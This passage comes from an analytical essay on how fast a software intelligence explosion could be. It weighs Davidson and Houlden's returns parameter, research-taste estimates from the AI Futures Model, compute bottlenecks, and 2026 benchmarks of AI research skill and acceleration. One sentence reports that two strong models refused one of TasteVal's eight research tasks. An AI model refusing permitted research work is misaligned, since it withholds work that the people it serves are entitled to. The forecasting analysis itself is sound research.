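Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, converts improvements in quality into extra workers and has no separate quantity for taste. If a better AI model speeds up progress by as much as doubling the number of AI workers would, Davidson and Houlden count the improvement as one doubling of software.

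Suppose researchers double the efficiency of AI training and use the gain to train a model with twice the effective compute. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that the better model is worth as much as multiplying the workforce by about 3.2 (1.7 doublings). Studies of human productivity suggest a factor of 5.7 (2.5 doublings). Davidson and Houlden trust the experiments more and settle on a factor of four (two doublings).

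Davidson illustrates the conversion with round numbers, assuming that a researcher who is one SD more productive is equivalent to three average researchers and that tripling the number of researchers makes progress 1.5 times as fast. If each further SD has the same effect, a nine-SD increase in productivity is equivalent to having nearly 20,000 times as many researchers and makes progress 38 times as fast.

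Davidson accepts that perhaps no number of average people could do what a genius does. He thinks the model can still convert quality into numbers of workers, because this unrealistic step should roughly cancel out another, the assumption that adding workers never stops helping. The important point is that each SD speeds up progress 1.5 times, which makes the curve log-linear. The developers of the AI Futures Model consider parallel workers a much less natural unit than research taste.

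Davidson later checked how much his estimates relied on quality. They implied that ten times as much effective compute would make research progress four times as fast. He then made a separate estimate from differences between human researchers. A survey of AI company researchers for AI 2027 suggested that a company staffed only by top researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed only by median researchers. Davidson combined this figure with AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of how much effective compute separates a weaker human expert from a stronger one. From these, he estimated that ten times as much effective compute would make research progress 2.2 times as fast.

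His first estimate was only 1.5, because he had compared the company of top researchers with a real company, which already employs some of them. After a thousandfold increase in effective compute, progress would be 64 times as fast with a factor of 4, and 11 times as fast with a factor of 2.2.

Davidson concluded that he might have given quality too much weight. But the lower figure may be an underestimate, because Greenblatt assumed that some of the extra compute would go into running more copies and making them think faster. Given Davidson's other assumptions, the lower figure also implies that training a model with twice the effective compute would help less than running twice as many copies of the old one, which he finds implausible. Lifland's December estimates imply that taste rises by a factor of about 1.8 with each tenfold increase in effective compute, which is much closer to the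 survey-based figure.

### Ideas beyond every human's reach

Both forecasts extend the human curve at roughly the same percentage gain per step. That gain might instead grow once AI systems pass the best humans. A very good human researcher works alongside others who are nearly as good and have already found many of the ideas they could find. The first AI system to surpass everyone would easily find many ideas that were almost impossible for anyone before it to find.

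Davidson finds this argument interesting and suggests looking for the same effect among people. Researchers nearer the top have fewer rivals for the hardest ideas, so each step up should bring a larger advantage. The AI 2027 survey compared the median researcher with the top one. Davidson guesses that comparing the tenth-best researcher with the best would suggest larger gains from ability.

If each SD multiplies research taste by 1.53, as in the AI Futures Model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has about 1.4 times the taste of one at the 99th. A ratio of two or three would suggest that returns grow near the top. The survey of 12 people showed no sign of this, since the gain per SD was about the same near the top as over the whole upper half. However, the survey asked about researchers in general, not the few at the very top.

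The advantage of having no rivals might also be brief. A company would presumably run thousands of copies of a new AI system, and all of them could find the same newly accessible ideas. Once they had found the easiest ones, the copies would be competing with equals, as human researchers do today. Each new system would then bring a burst of progress, but it could not sustain its full initial advantage over earlier systems.

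### Growth that feeds on itself

A steep curve of output against ability doesn't show whether AI progress would accelerate, because it describes a single moment, when everyone works from the same stock of knowledge. When AI systems do the research that improves AI, their output raises their own ability, but each discovery also leaves harder ones to make.

One condition for such a process to continue is what the philosopher David Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design a successor 10 percent better than itself, the tenth successor is 2.6 times as good as the original. If the improvements instead halve each time, starting at 10 percent, no successor is more than about 21 percent better than the original.

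The thesis leaves out how long each generation takes, and "10 percent better" depends on how we score intelligence. Davidson and Houlden use quantities that are easier to measure. Their *r* is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. Their best data come from Epoch AI's study of image-recognition programs. Each time the number of researchers doubled, the efficiency of training these programs doubled 1.4 times, a 2.6-fold rise.

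Once AI does all the research, each doubling of software also doubles the workforce, in Davidson and Houlden's units. With a fixed amount of computing power,

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(*p*/*r* − *p*)

Here *p* is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the workforce doubles. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is 0.3, so doubling the workforce makes progress only 23 percent faster, partly because workers get in each other's way and partly because they have to share the same computing power. In the exponent, −*p* is the gain from the larger workforce, and *p*/*r* is the loss from having used up the easier ideas. The gain exceeds the loss whenever *r* is above 1.

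The next table assumes the first doubling takes 11 days. Davidson and Houlden think software had been doubling about every three months, and that full automation would speed this up about eightfold.

| *r* | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.15 | 230 days |
| 1 | 1 | 114 days |
| 1.2 | 0.97 | 98 days |
| 2.4 | 0.89 | 70 days |

If *r* stayed above 1, software would become infinitely good in a finite time, which is impossible. Davidson and Houlden therefore assume that *r* falls steadily to zero as software approaches its physical limits. From their median starting value of 1.2, *r* would drop below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach those limits, and progress would then slow down.

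Progress can accelerate even if ability has no effect on output. If software improvements only made AI workers cheaper to run, and not cleverer, progress would still accelerate if *r* were 2, because each improvement would increase the number of workers. Progress can also slow down even if output rises convexly with ability. In the AI Futures Model with Lifland's December estimates, taste rises exponentially with each SD, but progress from taste alone slows down.

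### How the human evidence changes the forecasts

Davidson and Houlden use *r* to include human productivity in their forecast. They start with a value of 1.4 and double it because they count a doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of the workforce. They then raise it to about 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning. Finally, they reduce it to 1.2 because computing power would no longer be growing and they expect returns to get worse as software improves.

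The next table repeats this calculation with other values for the conversion. It keeps their other adjustments the same in percentage terms and retains their assumption that the true *r* could be up to three times higher or lower than the median.

| Doubling training efficiency is worth | Median *r* | Chance that progress accelerates at first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 doubling of the workforce | 0.6 | 27% |
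| 1.7 doublings (machine-learning experiments) | 1.0 | 51% |
| 2 doublings (Davidson and Houlden's choice) | 1.2 | 58% |
| 2.5 doublings (human productivity studies) | 1.5 | 68% |

Using the human studies instead of the machine-learning experiments would raise the estimated chance of acceleration from about 51 to 68 percent. If better models were worth only as much as a doubled workforce, acceleration would be unlikely.

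Forethought also estimates *r* while ignoring quality and counting only how many more copies a company could run. This estimate is between 1 and 2, so Davidson and Houlden consider acceleration fairly likely even without gains in quality. But they didn't reduce it for fixed computing power and worsening returns, as they did with their main estimate. The same reductions would lower it to between 0.3 and 0.6, so their case for acceleration seems to depend on quality more than they suggest.

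The equivalent question in the AI Futures Model is whether taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Under Lifland's median estimates from December, software has to double about four times for taste to double, and further progress is by then 2.4 times as hard. Researchers with twice the taste therefore need about 1.2 times as long (2.4 / 2) for the next doubling of taste. But in 38 percent of the model's simulations, which draw other values from the ranges Lifland considers plausible, taste alone is enough to make each doubling faster than the last.

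The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives newer estimates from three of the model's developers. Lifland raised his after seeing a forthcoming test of research taste by P-Zero Research. The next table shows what each set of estimates implies, using Lifland's December figure for how quickly ideas get harder to find for every set.

| Estimates | Best researcher's taste, relative to the median | Speed at which AI taste improves (Lifland in December = 1) | Length of each doubling of taste, relative to the last |
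|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 3.7 | 1 | 1.21 |
| Lifland, mid-2026 | 4 | 1.10 | 1.07 |
| Halstead, mid-2026 | 4.35 | 1.28 | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo, mid-2026 | about 4 | 1.43 | 0.89 |

Progress from taste alone slows down under both of Lifland's sets of estimates and accelerates under the other two. The developers largely agree about human researchers, and Lifland and Kokotajlo now give almost the same figure for the best researcher. Most of the disagreement is about how quickly AI systems move up the human curve, which data on human researchers' pay would do little to settle.

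Overall progress depends on more than how fast taste improves. In the same update, the AI Futures Project began to allow for the time a company needs to train a new model before it can use its software improvements, which made very fast progress less likely in its forecast.

### Limits on computing power and data

Better researchers can speed up progress only as far as computing power allows. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily AI companies can replace computing power with research labour, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, the two were substitutes, so a company with enough researchers could keep progressing with a fixed supply of chips. When they took into account that experiments may need to grow along with the largest AI models, the two became complements,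 so a shortage of chips would soon limit what extra researchers could add.

Davidson and Houlden assume something in between, and the AI Futures Model treats labour and computing power as slight complements. This choice affects the estimated value of researchers' ability as well as the value of adding more researchers. A thousand extra researchers need computing power for their experiments, whereas one researcher with better taste gets more from the experiments a company can already run. If computing power is very scarce, converting taste into an equivalent number of extra workers could therefore make taste look less valuable than it is.

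The growth equations may also be wrong for this purpose. Economists developed them for whole economies, where the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few percent a year. Forecasters now apply them to an AI workforce that could grow by orders of magnitude in a few years while becoming smarter. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds the evidence for increasing returns suggestive but highly uncertain, and recommends targeted experiments. One reader of the post would rather study what stops AI from automating real research tasks, such as how much data it needs and how well it can learn on the job.

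## Whether the human pattern holds for AI systems

These forecasts extend a curve based on human researchers to AI systems. That is risky even if the curve is right for humans, because AI systems get their ability in different ways and use it under different conditions. In 2026, several groups began to measure AI systems' research skills directly, so forecasters no longer have to rely on the human curve alone.

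### Brains and training compute

People all have the same kind of brain. The blog post *Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022) notes that human brains differ in size by less than a factor of two, yet people's IQs differ widely. Experience with AI models would suggest much smaller differences. A language model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts text. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* reproduces graphs from OpenAI in which loss falls steadily but very slowly as models grow. For training compute, the rule is roughly

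loss ∝ 1 / compute^0.05

Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 11 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. If brains followed the same rule, doubling a brain's computing power would lower its loss by only 3 percent.

A reader commenting on *Scaling laws vs individual differences* suggests why people don't fit this pattern. Developers can train one model at several sizes and keep everything else the same. Comparing people is more like comparing training runs with slightly different settings and some faulty chips. Differences in human ability would then mostly reflect how well each brain developed, whereas AI developers add compute and improve algorithms. A standard deviation of human ability therefore has no natural equivalent in training compute, and forecasters have to estimate how much compute it corresponds to.

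A slow fall in loss can still bring growing gains in output. Suppose a model's error rate on each step of a 50-step job starts at 5 percent and falls in proportion to its loss. Three successive tenfold increases in compute then raise its chance of finishing the job from 7.7 percent to 10.2, 13.2 and 16.5 percent. Each increase adds slightly more than the last, but the third uses 100 times as much extra compute as the first, so output is steeply concave in compute.

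The human data don't show which way the curve bends beyond the human range. It would steepen if AI systems could solve classes of problems that no person can, and flatten if they approached Chollet's limit on what a learner can infer from its information, or had to wait for the slow experiments Amodei describes.

### Schooling, resources and effort

Ability brings people other advantages, such as longer schooling and places in better laboratories, and the human curve includes the effects of those advantages. Holding education constant cut the return to ability in Malmö by more than half. If the return fell from 28 percent per SD to 12 percent, a lead of nine SDs would multiply pay by 2.8 instead of 9.2.

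A company can also supply such advantages more reliably than society does. Every copy of a model has the same training, and managers can give the best model as much computing power as they can afford. Many able children never consider becoming inventors, which flattens the human curve, but AI systems work on whatever their developers assign, though they sometimes refuse. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight research tasks, and two of the strongest refused to do one of them.

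### Uneven skills

A single score can hide large differences between an AI system's skills. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index (ECI). In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports overall ECI scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scores 170 on mathematics alone, but its software engineering score is 164, below Fable's 167.

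*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) also tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the same standards as human work. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65 percent. Their next versions roughly tied on the ECI, but in November *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that Fable averaged 82 percent and Astra still only 65. None of the six models in that test met the standard for an employee on any task.

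A graph of output against the ECI would therefore show two models with the same ability and results 17 points apart. With that much scatter, six models are too few to tell whether the curve bends. Percentages are also an awkward measure of output because they can't exceed 100. A rise from 65 to 82 percent increases the score by about a quarter but roughly halves the work left for an employee who has to finish the job. If a report is useless until it meets the full standard, neither model has produced anything useful.

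### Copies and retries

Companies can run thousands of copies of a model, so a weaker model can make up for its lower ability with more attempts. Suppose one model solves a type of problem on 2 percent of attempts and another on 10 percent, each attempt costs 2 dollars, and a program can check the answers. On average, the first model needs 50 attempts per solution, which cost 100 dollars, and the second needs 10, which cost 20 dollars. The better model's only advantage is lower cost, unless the weaker one's chance of success is so close to zero that no budget would cover enough attempts.

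Retries are worth much less when nobody can reliably pick out the good attempts. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tested this skill with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, where an experienced researcher had clearly preferred one proposal in each pair. Other experienced researchers shared that preference an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60 percent of the time, and the other models did about as well as guessing.

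If a system writes two proposals and has to choose one, a perfect judge gains, on average, half the difference in value between them compared with choosing at random. A judge who is right with probability *a* captures a share 2*a* − 1 of that gain, which is 20 percent at Fable 5's accuracy and 54 percent at the researchers'. Better judgement therefore makes extra attempts more valuable, but it also partly replaces them.

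Apart from Fable 5, models released over most of a year stayed near 50 percent accuracy on TASTE while scores on other benchmarks rose. Accuracy on TASTE therefore did not rise faster than general capability. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), which used a different test of judgement in long tasks, also found almost no difference between GPT-5.5 (59.5 percent) and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol (59.7 percent).

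The tests could partly explain these flat results. With 92 pairs, chance typically moves a score on TASTE by about five points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, removing that question raised the models' accuracy by 17 points.

Longer thinking can improve quality too. Fable 5 scored only 48 percent on its lowest effort setting. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while it waited for experiments, which let it reach the same results with about 1.4 times less computing power. This brought it roughly level with the newer Opus 5.5, but at 42 percent higher cost. The improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

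A large number of ideas doesn't seem to make up for weak judgement. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared over 90,000 AI-written research proposals, based on the literature up to 2025, with the papers researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the papers' general directions but rarely their concrete approaches. Expert reviewers, who didn't know which proposals came from AI, gave the lowest ratings to those whose ideas appeared in no human paper, which suggests that these weren't good ideas people had missed.

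### Research speed at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that AECI is growing at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and is 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

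Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Some progress comes from larger training runs, so better algorithms must be arriving perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes labour and computing power. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have grown four- to ninefold. Ideas also get harder to find, which raises Cotra's guess to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

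Cotra compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, and doubts that hiring any number of people would have achieved as much. Davidson and Houlden's estimate for parallel workers supports that doubt, since it implies that ten times as many workers would make progress only about twice as fast.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt that shows how far scarce computing power limits the gain from extra labour:

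software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With the same compute, ten times the labour makes progress 3.5 times as fast. Judgement that gets twice as much from each experiment has the same effect as doubling compute, and makes progress 1.4 times as fast. But if a company already had more good ideas than it could test, extra labour would add nothing, while the better judgement would double the speed of progress.

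Tadepalli mainly argues that Anthropic had good reason to buy more research compute as its researchers sped up. Under the formula, making software progress 2.5 times as fast requires 5.3 times the labour if compute doesn't change, but only 2.5 times if compute grows in proportion. Allowing for this, Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration is below half.

These figures can't show whether research output rose faster than capability, because AECI measures both. The scores measure the models' ability, and the speed at which scores rise measures the research the models help with. Progress is about twice as fast as it was when scores were lower, but that gives only two points on a curve. The acceleration would also disappear if each point near the top of the scale represented only about half as much improvement as a point lower down.

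### Four thousand mathematics problems

OpenAI's mathematics results look more like a sudden jump. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). The model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's post *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

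Earlier results were far fewer. In February, an OpenAI model probably solved at least five of ten unpublished problems from mathematicians' own research, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes one disproof in May of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and ten results in August on problems where there had been no progress on the main result for at least a decade.

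The tokens needed to find those ten solutions would have cost about $2,000, or $200 per problem. If each attempt by an older model had cost the same and been even a hundredth as likely to succeed, a solution would have cost about $20,000. That is cheap for a famous problem, so the August results suggest the new model could do things that older ones practically couldn't. But people may not have tried the older models on these problems very often.

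OpenAI used different problems each time and called the August results a selection, so the counts from February to October don't form a single curve. Even on a fixed list, the number of solutions could rise sharply while ability rose steadily. Suppose the difficulty of the 4,000 problems follows a bell curve, and a model solves every problem below its own level. A model that solves 372 is then 1.32 SDs below the average difficulty. The next table shows what happens if each new model is half an SD better than the last.

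| Model | Problems solved | Gain over the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps earlier | 40 | |
| One step earlier | 137 | 97 |
| October 2026 | 372 | 235 |
| One step later | 822 | 450 |
| Two steps later | 1,494 | 672 |
| Three steps later | 2,282 | 788 |
| Four steps later | 3,004 | 722 |

Equal steps in ability produce growing gains until about half the problems are solved, and shrinking gains after that. The curve's shape comes from how many problems are slightly too hard for each model.

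Existing tests can't measure how much better the October model was than its predecessors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Even a far better model could gain at most two more points, so output could rise sharply while measured ability hardly changed. OpenAI could learn much more by running its older models on the same 4,000 problems, with the same prompts, and plotting the number solved against training compute.

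### Taste in choosing experiments

*TasteVal*, the P-Zero Research test that led Lifland to raise his estimates, comes closest to measuring the curve for AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn had 20 models choose experiments and interpret the results, while one separate AI system wrote the code for all of them. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing time on one chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, and the best human attempt at each task became the baseline.

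A model's compute multiplier is the computing time the expert needs to reach a given score divided by the time the model needs. The best model, Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, so it would need about 17 hours of experiments to match 40 hours of the expert's. Before the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, the multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the ECI. Since then it has doubled with every 4.6 points, so on this scale the rise has been steeper than log-linear.

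The final scores show no such acceleration, having doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period. Both results can be true because progress slows during a long run. For example, an expert's score might rise by 0.1 with each doubling of computing time and reach 1.0 after 40 hours. The table shows models that improve at the same pace but start ahead of the expert.

| Model's score after 40 hours | Hours to reach the expert's final score | Compute multiplier |
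|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 40 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 20 | 2 |
| 1.2 | 10 | 4 |
| 1.3 | 5 | 8 |

Each extra 0.1 in the score doubles the multiplier. If final scores double every 14.6 months, rising from 0.5 to 0.6 takes 3.8 months, but rising from 1.0 to 1.1 takes 2.0 months. The multiplier therefore doubles faster and faster, even though the scores grow at a constant percentage rate. Some of the acceleration in *TasteVal* might have the same cause. The multiplier is still more useful to a company short of chips, but the scores are more useful to one that wants the best possible result after a fixed time.

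The tasks were easier to grade than much real research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tried fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks this could be chance. They also found no newly invented components in the 540 model submissions they labelled, but there were none in the experts' submissions either. The comparison disadvantaged the models in one respect, because an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and an expert's cost $9,123. For the same money, a company could run the model about 32 times and keep the best result.

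### An experiment to measure the curve

A direct test would use models that differ only in training compute. A developer could train eight models with the same method, each with three times as much compute as the one before, so that the last would have about 2,000 times as much as the first. Compute has natural units, so researchers wouldn't need an ability scale. They would give every model the same tools and measure output in natural units too, such as the computing time a discovery saves. As with programmers, some tasks should be very hard, and failures should count as zero.

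Researchers should run each model alone and then as 10, 100 and 1,000 copies, with and without an automatic check on the results. They could then work out how many copies of each model match one copy of the next. If it took five copies at every step, each threefold increase in compute would be worth a fivefold increase in the number of copies. If the number rose, quality would be getting harder to replace with quantity as models improve, and at some step no number of copies might be enough.

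*TasteVal* suggests how large such a study would need to be. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 5.5's multiplier runs from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results vary so much between the eight tasks. Narrowing it to about 20 percent either way would take a little over 100 tasks, and two expert attempts at each would cost about $2 million. Comparing models with each other would take fewer tasks, because the errors in their scores tend to go in the same direction. If the experts also took a reasoning test, researchers could plot human output against ability on the same tasks and compare the curve's shape with that of the models' curve.
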